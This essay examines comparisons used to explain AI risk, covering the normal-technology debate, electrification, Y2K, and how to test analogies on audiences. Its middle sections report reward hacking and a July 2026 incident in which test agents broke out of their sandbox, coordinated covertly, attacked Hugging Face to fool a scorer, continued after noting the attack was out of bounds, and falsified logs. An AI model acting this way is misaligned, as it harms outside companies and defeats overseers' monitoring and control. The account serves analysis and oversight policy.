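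In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) stress that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. It doesn't mean harmless either. In their original essay, they compare AI to the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and exploitation, and they expect AI to worsen inequality and surveillance unless governments act. They also describe how steamboat, meatpacking and mining companies competed by neglecting safety until regulation made them bear the cost.

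They want governments to regulate mainly how people use AI, though they also support transparency rules for developers. Their main defence against misuse and misalignment is resilience, which means limiting the damage wherever it comes from. A model that writes a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so they would rely on email filters and secure browsers to stop the fraud. They oppose limits on who may have powerful AI, because such limits concentrate power in a few companies and fail badly if someone steals a model.

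Narayanan and Kapoor admit that one part of this programme, making powerful models widely available, would be a mistake if they are wrong about superintelligence. Wide availability helps defenders and competition, but it could also make a superintelligent system harder to control. Early-warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and compulsory reports of serious incidents would help whether or not they are right.

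### How factories electrified

Narayanan and Kapoor take their main historical example from the economic historian Paul David, who in 1990 compared computers to the dynamo, or electric generator. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in New York in 1882. Electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and did not pass half until about 1919.

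In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, which drove the machines through belts. Owners had to arrange the machines around the shafts, often over several floors. Many of the first owners to buy an electric motor replaced the steam engine with it and kept everything else, which saved them very little. The large gains came when each machine had its own motor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, use lighter single-storey buildings, and stop one machine without stopping the rest. They also had to train workers differently and give them more freedom. Few owners would tear down a factory that still worked, so many waited until they needed a new one. Productivity in American manufacturing rose quickly in the 1920s.

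Other technologies were also slow to raise productivity. DeLong, in *MAMLM as a General Purpose Technology*, notes that computers did not clearly raise American productivity until the late 1990s, and according to IMF (2025), Britain's gains from steam came only after 1830. Several years before ChatGPT appeared, Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson observed in *Artificial Intelligence and the Modern Productivity Paradox* that AI was making impressive advances in the laboratory even though productivity growth had fallen by half or more.

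This is good evidence about large economic effects, though it comes from only a few technologies. But the delay occurred because factories were expensive to rebuild, whereas a law firm can start using a chatbot today without rebuilding its office. The firm still has to decide who checks the chatbot's work and who is responsible for mistakes, so AI also requires reorganizing work, but nobody knows whether that will take five years or forty.

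### How quickly people are adopting AI

Both sides can find adoption figures that support them, because "using AI" can mean asking one question a month or handing over most of a job. The first two rows of the table come from Narayanan and Kapoor, and the next three from AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a 2025 reply to them. The last two come from the US Census Bureau's business survey and the consultancy McKinsey.

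| Who | Measure | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| American adults, August 2024 | Use generative AI at all | 40% |
| American workers, August 2024 | Share of work hours spent using it | 0.5–3.5% |
| Doctors, 2024 | Use ChatGPT for clinical decisions | 76% |
| Legal professionals, 2024 | Use AI at all | 79%, up from 19% a year earlier |
| Government employees, 2025 | Use AI daily or several times a week | 51% |
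| American firms, August 2026 | Use AI at all | 22%, up from 18% eight months earlier |
| Firms with revenue above $1 billion, August 2026 | Expanding their use of AI agents | 40%, up from 27% a year earlier |

The gap between the professionals and the firms is probably partly because people use AI on their own initiative. A doctor can ask ChatGPT about a treatment without the hospital buying anything, and a firm's survey answer may reflect only the AI use its managers know about. The surveys also asked different people different questions, so the table can't show how large this effect is.

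If the share of firms using AI kept rising by 4 points every eight months, it would reach half in about 2031, less than nine years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took 37 years after Edison's power station to supply half of factory power. AI seems to be spreading much faster, but a firm counts as a user even if only one department drafts emails with it, while the electricity figure measures how much work the motors did. The 2024 figure for work hours is a closer comparison, and it was tiny. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it implied a rise in labour productivity of at most 0.875 percentage points, assuming AI made those hours about a quarter more productive.

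AI use is also growing faster than its measured benefits. In McKinsey's survey, the share of firms reporting any effect of AI on their earnings stayed at 37% for a year while the use of agents grew. Factories that replaced the steam engine with an electric motor but kept the belts also saw little benefit at first. The survey figures fit David's account so far, but they would look much the same in the early years of a faster change.

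### The reply from the AI 2027 team

The AI Futures Project published *AI 2027* in April 2025, the same month as Narayanan and Kapoor's essay. In its scenario, AI systems take over AI research and soon become far more capable than people. Replying to the essay, the AI Futures Project argues that the most aggressive users set the pace of adoption, not the most cautious. For example, a hospital may spend years choosing a sepsis tool while its doctors consult a chatbot every day.

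The users who matter most in the reply's argument are the AI companies. They are skilled at using AI, few regulations slow them down, and they can apply a new model to their own research as soon as it works. The slow reorganisation of accounting firms would not delay this. The reply also questions why learning from the real world must take AI systems decades, since a teenager can learn to drive in months. It attributes the difference to current systems learning less from each example, which could improve.

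Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that further research might show the true risk to be zero. They don't think governments should base policy on estimates of its probability. AI Futures Project answers that great uncertainty about a danger is no reason to act as if it didn't exist, and points to people who thought in early 2020 that a Covid pandemic was too uncertain to prepare for. This is a fair objection to doing nothing, but a weaker one to resilience, which Narayanan and Kapoor recommend partly because it would also help against misaligned systems.

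The two sides later found that they agreed on more than the titles of their work suggested. In *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues (2025) define "strong AGI" as AI that can do virtually everything people can, just as well but faster and cheaper. They all accept that AI will be a normal technology until it approaches that point, and that strong AGI within the next decade would not be normal. Narayanan and Kapoor say it would mean that their view had failed. All of them want independent audits and transparency from developers, and none of them would let current AI systems control critical infrastructure on their own.

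They therefore still disagree mainly about whether AI research can speed itself up without waiting for the rest of the world. Narayanan and Kapoor expect a shortage of real-world data and experience to limit this, but they admit they are more likely to be wrong if AI systems learn to improve themselves. An August 2026 essay that they list in *At a glance* uses two case studies to argue that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research. These cases are early evidence about current agents and can't settle what later ones will do.

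Other critics object to the conclusion drawn from slow adoption. *AI is not normal technology* accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first, but denies that this makes AI like earlier technologies. Prospect's writer is sympathetic to the normal-technology argument but worries that "normal" makes AI sound as understandable as older machines. The education writer Watters (2026), in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, objects from the position that AI companies already have too much influence. Calling AI "normal" can suggest that it is acceptable as well as familiar, and a teacher who wants to keep AI out of the classroom has good reason to resist that suggestion.

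### Harm that does not wait for adoption

Slow adoption by businesses offers very little protection against misuse. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), writing that an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". Their case for calm about misuse depends instead on whether AI helps defenders more than attackers.

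The essay has some good evidence from computer security. Automated tools have been better than people at finding certain software flaws for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them to repair their own systems, often with better access to the code than attackers had. But the essay also describes a period when 15-year-olds could bring down major websites, and it predicts that AI-enabled attacks will put schools, hospitals and power grids at real risk. Someone has to pay to make these systems resilient, and the essay acknowledges that American governments have done little of that work so far.

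Narayanan and Kapoor also argue in their original essay that risks come mainly from deployment, meaning the use of AI in the world, and not from development. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a counterexample, because OpenAI's agents carried it out during a test, not while a customer was using them. The damage was limited, and Narayanan and Kapoor would probably point out that better security at Hugging Face might have prevented it. But a law that covered only the uses of AI could have missed the test.

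In their latest statement, *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "transformative" and say that institutions need serious reform. It is therefore a misuse of "normal technology" to cite it as a reason to do nothing or as a case against all AI laws. As Jotwell points out, the argument doesn't extend to laws on harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

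### Deaths before safety rules

Electricity became safe largely because people responded to accidents. In October 1889 John Feeks, who repaired telegraph lines, touched a live wire above a Manhattan street and died in front of a lunchtime crowd. New York State had passed a law five years earlier requiring companies to bury their wires, but they had resisted it. After Feeks's death, the city sent crews to cut down dangerous wires. Fire insurers and engineers agreed on a national wiring code in 1897, 15 years after Edison's power station opened.

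Fire safety rules have a similar history. The Great Fire of London destroyed about 13,000 houses in 1666, and Parliament then required builders to use brick or stone. These rules support the case for resilience because they made buildings harder to burn and left people free to light fires. But Londoners were still able to rebuild, and adapting after the harm works only if the first serious accident leaves people able to do so.

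Printing did its worst damage through what people read. The *Malleus Maleficarum*, a handbook for prosecuting witches, first appeared in the 1480s, and European courts executed roughly 40,000 to 50,000 people for witchcraft over the next few centuries. Printing was not the only cause, but in 2024 Kerice Doten-Snitker and colleagues found that trials in Central European cities tended to increase after new editions of the book. Printed pamphlets also spread the religious disputes that led to decades of war. Few people would say Europe should have banned the press, which also spread science and literacy. Still, people who compare AI to printing to argue for calm are citing a technology whose benefits took generations to arrive and whose victims had no say.

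### Y2K and the prevention paradox

Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they could mistake 2000 for 1900. Years before 2000, this fault was already making some card machines reject credit cards with a 2000 expiry date. Forecasts ranged from wrong bills to blackouts, bank failures and accidental missile launches. The economist Edward Yardeni put the chance of a global recession at 70%. Governments and companies spent an estimated $300 billion to $600 billion on checks and repairs, including about $100 billion in the United States.

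Most of the failures on the day were minor. A video shop in New York State charged a customer $91,250 because its computer recorded a film as a century overdue. A few were more serious. The United States lost information from some spy satellites for several hours. In Sheffield, a hospital computer miscalculated the ages of pregnant women, and 154 of them received wrong estimates of their baby's chance of having Down's syndrome. Staff did not find the fault until May.

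Sceptics use this quiet outcome to argue that experts exaggerate technological dangers, and programmers reply that it was quiet because they fixed the code. People often call this the prevention paradox: successful prevention removes the evidence that it was needed. (The epidemiologist Geoffrey Rose first used the term for something else, a measure that helps a population a great deal but each person very little.)

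Where repairs were made, the quiet outcome of Y2K is only weak evidence of a false alarm, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose someone thinks Y2K was equally likely to be a false alarm or a real danger, and that repairs had an 80% chance of preventing a real one. A quiet New Year then raises the probability of a false alarm only from 50% to 56%. Suppose also that a country that made no repairs had just a 20% chance of avoiding trouble if the danger was real. A quiet New Year there raises the probability of a false alarm from 50% to 83%. Countries that prepared little therefore provide much better evidence about whether the danger was real than the United States does.

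Countries that prepared less for Y2K mostly did fine. Italy started late, and Russia spent a tiny fraction of what the United States did. The American government was worried enough to let non-essential embassy staff leave Russia and Ukraine, but neither country had a major breakdown. In 2005 the economist John Quiggin used cases like these, and the many small businesses and schools that had done little to prepare, to argue that much of the spending was unnecessary.

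The comparison isn't a clean test, though, because Russia relied less on computers and had more staff who could run equipment by hand. Countries that started late could also install software that American companies had already corrected, and learn from earlier starters which systems needed checking. The most reasonable conclusion is that many repairs to billing, payroll and banking systems were worth making, but the predictions of a general collapse were wrong. Much of the fear concerned chips inside industrial equipment, few of which turned out to depend on the year.

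Y2K is a poor guide to AI, whether it is used to argue for calm or for alarm. Programmers knew the exact date of the problem and could set a computer's clock forward to see what would break. They also knew how to repair the fault, and a bank that left it in place would have harmed mainly itself. Nobody knows when an AI system might become dangerous, and a developer that skips safety work can gain customers while other people bear much of the risk. A sceptic who expects AI risk to pass as quietly as Y2K did should be able to say what the repairs are and who is making them.

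## What comparisons with hazards leave out about AI agents

Agency here means a system's capacity to pursue a goal over many steps and change its plan when something obstructs it. Nuclear warheads, viruses, a warming climate and cigarettes lack this capacity, as did the Y2K bug, which stayed where it was while programmers looked for it. A virus can evolve around a vaccine, but only by chance, whereas an AI agent can try several ways past a safeguard and keep the one that works.

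Leaving agency out does little harm in a discussion of how many people a weapon could kill, but it matters much more in a discussion of misalignment, because listeners then need to understand how an AI system could pursue something its makers didn't want and why its makers might have trouble stopping it.

### How training produces aims that nobody chose

Survey respondents who said AI only does what people program it to do were describing an older kind of software. Developers train a model instead, and much of the training for agents works by trial and error:

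1. The developer gives the model a task and lets it make many attempts.
2. A scoring program checks each result and rewards success.
3. The training process adjusts the model so that whatever it did in the rewarded attempts becomes more likely.

The scoring program checks only what its designers thought to measure, so a cheat that produces the right result can score as high as honest work. Researchers call this reward hacking. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an old example in which an AI system playing a boat-racing game hit the same targets over and over instead of finishing the race. In a newer example from the company's technical report, OpenAI told an agent to set the time on a social media post, but the page had no control for that. The agent took over the computer it was working on, changed the time and received its reward.

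Broken tasks like that one are especially likely to teach cheating. In a hypothetical task with no honest solution, a model might cheat successfully in one attempt out of 100. The 99 honest attempts would get no reward, so training would strengthen only the cheating. OpenAI tries to repair such tasks but says it runs too many tasks to catch every broken one.

A model can also learn the wrong aim even when the scoring is correct. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an AI system to collect a coin that was always at the far end of a video game level. When they moved the coin, the system often ran past it to the end of the level. Collecting the coin and reaching the end had earned the same reward in training, so the researchers couldn't tell which aim the system had learned until they moved the coin.

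Habits from training can therefore appear where nobody expected them. OpenAI found that agents probed forbidden parts of their environment increasingly often during one of the training runs behind the model that later led the attack on Hugging Face. It had also trained agents to work together through an official tool, and it believes this is why some began to communicate through improvised channels. Some of the training in effect rewarded getting a passing score by any available route, though nobody at OpenAI chose that as an aim.

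### Safeguards against something that searches

A software barrier with an undiscovered flaw can hold for years if no program ever tests it. But an agent that can't finish its task any other way may test the barrier, and other agents may do the same. Suppose each of 1,000 agents has an independent one-in-1,000 chance of finding the flaw. The chance that at least one finds it is about 63%. Probably only one or two would get out this way, but if they can tell the others about the flaw, all 1,000 might.

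A capable agent may seek access or avoid interruption even if its final aim isn't hostile, unless its developers train it not to. Passwords, information and computing time are useful for almost any task, and an agent can't finish its work if someone switches it off. OpenAI reports that some agents in the July incident stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and passwords that might be useful to the group.

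### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026 OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could break into software. Each task gives an agent a program with a known flaw, and the agent has to use that flaw to retrieve hidden data. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of the tasks are impossible. The company had switched off several of its usual safeguards for the test. It intended the agents to work separately and without open internet access.

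On 8 July an agent that had judged its task impossible left a request for help in a software store that other agents also used. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work for METR and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations.

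The agents divided up the work, and one handed out assignments that eventually involved hundreds of others. After an agent accidentally posted under another's name, some began signing their messages so others could check who sent them. Some ran experiments that could ruin their own results but would give the others useful information.

According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it, rather than to steal answers. Within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task. But they had read a published description of the test and concluded that the scorer would also check how they got the data. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check, so the agents could have passed without attacking anyone.

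Many agents wrote in their reasoning, the text a model produces as it works, that the attack was outside their task, and then carried on. The agents' reasoning doesn't support the first half of Fortune's (2026) heading from July, "The AI didn’t know it was hacking, it was just completing a task". One agent gave as its reasons, "task impossible, peers doing it." Another held back from harming a real company until a fellow agent posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. A few refused to take part. Wijk and colleagues found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that alerted one.

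The agents also adapted after OpenAI unknowingly erased an earlier message board they had been using, when it rebuilt the software store in early July following an outage. Within a day of the tests restarting, agents had set up new boards by different means. But many of the agents stopped running on 12 July for reasons the investigators couldn't determine, and Hugging Face locked out the rest the next day.

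This evidence has limits. OpenAI chose the dates that the outside investigators could examine and had the right to remove non-public information from their report. The investigators had six days on site and relied heavily on AI, mainly GPT-5.6 Sol, to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. That model had played a small part in the attack. They also had no mandate to study how the behaviour arose in training, so OpenAI is the only source for that explanation.

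OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario". Its later tests found that giving the model ChatGPT's usual instructions and software could make such break-ins more than 100 times rarer. This is reassuring about ordinary use, but less so when a company runs tens of thousands of agents at once, since a single agent started the main message board.

### Misuse, leak or accident

"Misuse" describes the attack poorly because no person directed it. OpenAI expects criminals to copy the method, and the word would fit those attacks. Some security researchers prefer "leak", which fits the failure of containment. But the agents, unlike anything that can leak from a laboratory, opened the way out themselves and then picked a target.

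The programmer Willison (2026) calls the attack "accidental" in the title of *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, and OpenAI did not intend it. But if an accident means harm that the system did not predict, the word is wrong for the agents, because many of them had written that they were breaking into another company's computers.

Of the usual categories, only misalignment covers the rest, including the joint effort to fool the scorer and the decision to continue after recognising that the attack was out of bounds. But it covers little of OpenAI's own role. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out. On 27 June, for example, staff traced an alert to an ExploitGym test in which agents were using an improvised message board, and on-call staff advised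 that the test could continue.

### Five properties of the sources

The table compares AI agents with the main things people use to explain AI, and also with companies, which are a closer match than most.

| Source | Has aims | Adapts to opposition | Copies itself | People build it on purpose | Brings wide benefits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon | No | No | No | Yes | No, unlike nuclear power |
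| Virus | No | Only by evolving | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Warming climate | No | No | No | No | No, though the fuels behind it do |
| Cigarette | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Asteroid | No | No | No | No | No |
| Alien civilisation | Yes | Yes | Probably | No | Unknown |
| Electricity | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Company | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Often |
| AI agent | In effect | Yes | Possibly | Yes | Yes |

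The word "possibly" is needed because people can easily copy a model, but an agent could copy itself only if it had access to the model's files and somewhere to run them. Like AI agents, the aliens in Russell's message have aims and could adapt, but people don't build them.

A company shares four of the five properties with an AI agent. Making Science Public describes a 2022 paper by Murray-Rust, Nicenboim and Lockton that calls corporations "slow AIs", because corporations and AIs can both pursue a goal in ways that harm people. The tobacco comparison already includes opponents of this kind, the cigarette makers. The main difference is that a company is made up of people, who can refuse orders and can be punished by a court.

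Counting matches doesn't show which comparison is best. An asteroid has none of the five properties, but comparing AI to one is still a good way to explain why a small chance of extinction matters. The first two columns are important when a speaker wants to explain loss of control.

### Guarding access and checking behaviour

Someone who thinks of AI as a passive hazard will mainly ask who can get hold of it, which leads to export controls, background checks on customers and better protection against theft. None of these would have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because the model that led it was an internal prototype that OpenAI never planned to release, and no outsider was using it.

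The tests lacked a check on what the agents were doing. OpenAI has software that reads agents' written reasoning and raises an alarm, but it hadn't applied it to these tests. OpenAI says the current version of this software would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. The outside investigators didn't check that claim, and OpenAI has improved its monitoring since the attack, when it already knew what had happened.

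Several policies follow from treating the system as something that acts. OpenAI now expects staff who receive a severe alert to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. It is also changing its training to reward agents for reporting a broken task or stopping safely. The Decoder reports that METR wants AI companies to log such incidents and investigate the worst of them, including how training led to the behaviour, ideally with independent researchers. A regulator could require all of these measures, but people who think of AI as similar to nuclear weapons or tobacco have no reason to consider them.

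Guarding access is still necessary, because a thief could use a stolen model for similar attacks, and stronger barriers would also have made this attack harder. Checking behaviour can fail too, because agents may try to defeat the checks. In about 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined, agents had falsified part of the record of their actions. Those cases were small, obvious tests aimed at the automated scorer, and the agents rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people. But the investigators couldn't rule out that they had missed better forgeries.

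### The case against words that suggest a mind

Many scholars would raise two serious objections to words used here, such as "aims", "motive" and "refused". They argue that these words mislead the public about what AI is and let companies avoid blame.

People easily attribute minds to things. In a classic experiment described in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026), people watched triangles and circles move around a screen and described a story of pursuit, fear and escape. Fluent language makes the impression of a mind much stronger. Even a verb can contribute, as "says" does in "ChatGPT says that Paris is the capital of France", by making the program sound like a speaker with intentions. The review lists 21 risks of treating AI as human, including risks to people's knowledge, emotions and institutions.

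This mistake is easy to make when reading the record of the Hugging Face attack. Agents wrote "OH MY GOD!" when they found the message board and urged one another to make a "sacrifice" for the group. A person might use the same words, but the models learned to write from people, so the words are poor evidence that the agents felt excited or brave.

The objection about blame applies even if the description of the agents is accurate. Making Science Public notes that calling a chatbot's false statement a "hallucination" shifts blame from the developer to the model. It also describes a 2025 radiology paper by Ursin, Fürholzer and Salloch, who argue that calling AI an "assistant" or "ally" lets responsibility move away from the people who should have it, whereas "tool" keeps it with the radiologist. Olivia Guest and colleagues go further and describe even "learn" and "reason" as harmful when applied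 to machines.

OpenAI writes in its own account of the attack that its agents took "dangerous actions that no human directed". No human directed the attack, but people at OpenAI decided to run the tests, switch off safeguards and leave the monitoring off. A headline about rogue agents omits those decisions, so a reader may conclude that nobody could have prevented the attack.

### Describing goals without claiming consciousness

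The usual reply is that a system can behave as if it had a goal without being conscious. Freire and colleagues are generally wary of describing AI in human terms, but they allow "as-if" descriptions of a system's goals or memory. They distinguish agency, which includes planning and self-control, from experience, which includes pain and pleasure. They also propose the term "agentic tool" for a system that can pursue specified goals with some independence while people set its objectives and limits.

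The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a practical reason for talking this way. The easiest way to predict a chess program's next move is to treat it as wanting to win, and this works whether or not it wants anything. People can also test such descriptions by checking what they predict. If the agents in July had only wanted answers, they should have stopped once they could produce them. They continued, which fits the aim of getting past the scorer much better. Someone told only that the software malfunctioned would not predict the long effort to fool the scorer or the new message boards.

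Careful wording can preserve the evidence without making a claim about a mind. METR (2025) wrote that AI systems "are aware" that cheating goes against users' intentions, "and cheat anyway". A stricter version would be that the systems wrote that users would not want the cheating, and then cheated. This is just as alarming and doesn't depend on what awareness is.

The reply is partly convincing, and an explanation of misalignment that avoided all talk of goals would be very hard to follow. But "agentic tool" is an imperfect replacement, because a listener who hears "tool" may again conclude that AI does only what its user wants. Yet nobody specified an attack on Hugging Face, and some agents took on goals from other agents. Ordinary listeners may also forget the "as if". Freire and colleagues warn that people may respond to a system as a mind even when they know it is a computer.

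Distinguishing goals from consciousness doesn't settle who is to blame, but saying that AI agents have goals doesn't require excusing the company behind them. A speaker can say that OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face to get past a scorer, and also that OpenAI trained them, switched off safeguards and missed the warnings.

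## Wording a comparison and testing it before use

A writer who starts with a vivid source, such as the atomic bomb, has to accept whatever inferences come with it. It is safer to decide first what listeners should conclude about AI, and then look for a source that supports that conclusion. Blair and colleagues cite the historian Ernest May's finding that policymakers tend to rely on the first comparison that comes to mind. A more careful procedure has five steps:

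1. Write down, in literal words, the one inference that the comparison must carry.
2. Choose a source that supports this inference and that the audience already understands.
3. State the main limit in the same passage, before the recommendation, and say what to do about it.
4. Name who should act and what they should do.
5. Write the passage again without the comparison, and use that version if it does as well.

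### The evidence behind the steps

A comparison has to support the policy itself. In a scenario from one experiment by Blair and colleagues, a president ordered a limited strike on Iran's nuclear sites and cited either the Vietnam War or the Philippine–American War. Both wars were warnings against overthrowing a government, so they explained why he had rejected that option but not why a strike was right. Neither analogy had a detectable effect, but analogies that supported the chosen policy more directly did, such as one comparing a Chinese base in Panama to the Cuban Missile Crisis. The scenarios also differed in other ways, so this evidence is only suggestive.

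Listeners may also miss the connection unless someone points it out. Gray and Holyoak (2021), in *Teaching by Analogy*, describe a 1980 experiment in which students were asked how a doctor could destroy a stomach tumour with rays without harming the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. About 10% of students found the solution unaided. Among students who had just read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many roads, about 40% found it, and another 30% did so after a hint that the story might help. A writer should therefore say which part of the source corresponds to which part of AI. Gray and Holyoak warn that analogies help most when people already know a lot about the subject, and that what seems like common knowledge may not be.

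A writer who states a limit of a comparison should also answer it. In a 1999 meta-analysis, O'Keefe found that messages which raised an objection and answered it were more credible and persuasive than one-sided messages, at least outside advertising. Messages that left the objection unanswered were less persuasive than one-sided messages and no more credible. These findings concern objections to arguments, but they probably apply to the limits of analogies too. CSUN's *Teaching with Analogies*, a guide for science teachers, puts the limits before the conclusion. Its example compares a pulsar, a spinning star that emits radio waves, to a lighthouse. The teacher matches the star to the lamp, gives the limit that the star may spin 30 times a second, and then draws conclusions.

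Some evidence also supports naming an action. *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness* (O'Keefe and Hoeken, 2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 choices that writers face. The average correlation with persuasion was 0.10 for making a recommendation specific, 0.20 for showing that the recommended action works, and 0.07 for using a metaphor.

These averages are a poor guide to any particular message. O'Keefe and Hoeken estimate that a new study comparing metaphor with literal wording could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −0.12 to 0.25. On an evenly divided question, that means between 12 points less support and 25 points more. Only 15 of the 30 choices had enough studies to take the audience or the type of message into account, and 97% of the resulting ranges still included both negative and positive values. A writer who follows all five steps may still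 produce a passage that does harm, so the passage needs testing.

### Rewriting "AI is the new atomic bomb"

This sentence doesn't say what AI and the bomb have in common. A listener could conclude that AI will kill millions of people in an instant, that America must build it first, or that the government already has it under guard. If the writer wants to show that the United States and China could limit the most capable AI systems even though neither trusts the other, the inference is that rivals can agree to limits if inspectors can track something they both need.

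Nuclear inspection is a better source for this comparison than the bomb, because the inference is about checking rather than destruction. A second draft might be, "Inspectors could keep track of AI chips the way they keep track of uranium."

That is much clearer, but it suggests that counting chips would be enough. The main limit is copying, since no count of chips would reveal a copied system. The draft also doesn't say who should send the inspectors or where. The third draft deals with both problems:

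> Nuclear inspectors track the uranium and plutonium that countries need to build bombs. Inspectors could also track the chips that companies need to train the most capable AI systems. They could not track the finished systems, because a thief can copy one and leave the original in place. The United States and China should therefore let inspectors into their largest data centres and make companies protect finished systems from theft.

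The last step is to delete the first sentence and the word "also". The remaining passage explains the policy just as well. The comparison adds a precedent, since countries that distrusted each other have accepted inspections before. That helps readers who doubt that rivals would ever agree, but the comparison may only remind others of Hiroshima or Iran.

Neither version explains how an AI system could act against its developer's wishes. A writer who wants to explain that should go back to the first step and choose a different inference.

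### Six versions to compare

A good test randomly assigns each participant to one of six groups, or arms:

| Arm | What people read |
|---|---|
| No message | Nothing |
| Literal | Inspectors should keep track of AI chips |
| Nuclear | The same, with the comparison to nuclear inspectors |
| Chemical | The same, with a comparison to inspectors who check chemical plants for weapons production |
| Nuclear with limit | The nuclear passage, plus the problem of copying and what to do about it |
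| Chemical with limit | The chemical passage, plus the same problem and remedy |

The chemical weapons comparison is a useful alternative to test because inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention visit private factories, which are more like AI companies than a weapons programme is. However, these inspections are probably less well known. Both comparisons support the same policy, so any difference in how readers respond is likely to come from what AI is being compared to. The two passages should also be about the same length.

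The literal arm is the most important one to include. Blair and colleagues' results suggest that without it, researchers could credit the comparison with an effect that came from simply offering a reason.

Researchers should also give every arm the same definition of AI, or none, because a definition can affect participants' responses. In a pilot with 250 people, the FrameWorks Institute found that reading a one-sentence definition of AI as a process for finding patterns in data improved people's understanding.

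Some participants will click through without reading. FrameWorks kept each message on the screen for at least 30 seconds and removed people who finished the survey in less than a third of the median time. Removing fast finishers can make the arms less comparable, because people with no message to read finish sooner and are more likely to be removed. It is better to check attention before anyone reads a message, as Blair and colleagues did.

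### What to measure

People's ratings of their own understanding are unreliable. In *Do Analogies in Geoscience Textbooks Inflate Judgments of Understanding?*, Griffin, Hildenbrand and Wiley (2025) showed 61 students short statements about geology. Half of the students saw versions with a brief analogy, such as magma rising like oil in salad dressing. They rated their chance of understanding a text on the subject at 3.45 out of 5, compared with 2.96 for the others. In a second experiment, 54 students read longer texts, and the analogies didn't improve their test scores. With or without analogies, students overestimated their scores by about 1.2 questions out of five.

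The test should therefore ask questions that have correct answers, such as whether an inspector who counts chips would notice that someone had copied a trained system. Anyone who says yes has assumed that AI is more like uranium than it is.

**Credibility.** Participants can rate how honest and well informed the writer seems. Stating a limit might improve these ratings even if it doesn't change anyone's view of the policy.

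**Support for named policies.** The main question should be whether people support letting inspectors into large data centres. It helps to also ask about a policy the passage doesn't argue for, such as government ownership of AI companies. If the nuclear passages raise support for government ownership too, listeners have probably inferred that states should own AI because they own nuclear weapons. Asking how worried people are will show whether a passage frightens them without raising their support for inspections.

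Measuring opinions is a reasonable substitute for measuring behaviour here. *Persuasive Message Pretesting Using Non-Behavioral Outcomes* compares results from 317 studies and finds that the relative effectiveness of two messages is very similar for attitudes, intentions and behaviour. So the test can indicate which passage is likely to work better, but not how many people will write to their representative. Researchers disagree about whether people can judge for themselves how persuasive a message is, so a test shouldn't rely on asking them.

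Before they see the list of policies, people in every arm should answer the same question in their own words, such as "What, if anything, should governments do about advanced AI, and why?" Two coders who don't know which passage each person read can then sort the answers by inference. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026) uses a more indirect method. Participants described a pictured conversation between a person and a chatbot before and after they read a packet of material about AI. A similar task could show whether people start using a comparison's language without being asked about it.

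### Preregistration, follow-up and a rival comparison

Preregistration means publishing the plan before collecting any data. The plan should give the main question, the sample size, the rules for removing participants, the categories for open answers and the differences that the researchers will test. In this design there are five:

- Literal against no message
- Nuclear against literal
- Chemical against literal
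- Nuclear with its limit against nuclear without it
- Chemical with its limit against chemical without it

The dispute over crime metaphors, where moving one policy from "enforcement" to "reform" after the fact reversed a result, shows why this matters. Preregistration also makes failed predictions visible. Blair and colleagues predicted in their preregistration that analogies to past failures would persuade people more than analogies to past successes, and they reported finding no evidence for it.

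Researchers should question everyone again after two to four weeks, because the effect may fade, or it could grow in the arms that include a limit. In a "sleeper effect", people discount a message at first, for example because its source isn't credible, but find it more persuasive later. Kumkale and Albarracín's meta-analysis found that persuasion grew over time when both the arguments and the reason for discounting them had made a strong first impression. The growth was larger when the reason came after the message. Nobody seems to have shown that a stated limit behaves the same way, but people could plausibly remember the comparison to uranium and forget the limit about copying. The follow-up should repeat the question about copied systems. The finding about order is also a reason to put the limit before the recommendation instead of in a closing caveat.

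At the end of the follow-up, all participants should read a rival comparison, such as the claim that AI is like electricity and governments should regulate only its uses, and then answer the policy question again. If the tested comparison loses its advantage at this point, it will probably lose it in a public debate too.

### How many people the test needs

For a yes-or-no question, the number of people needed in each arm is approximately

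*n* = 2 × *p*(1 − *p*) × (*a* + *b*)² ÷ *d*²

Here *p* is the share of people who support the policy and *d* is the smallest difference worth detecting. The value of *a* depends on how often the researchers will accept a false alarm, and is 1.96 at the usual 5% level. The value of *b* depends on power, the chance of detecting a real difference, and is 0.84 for 80% power.

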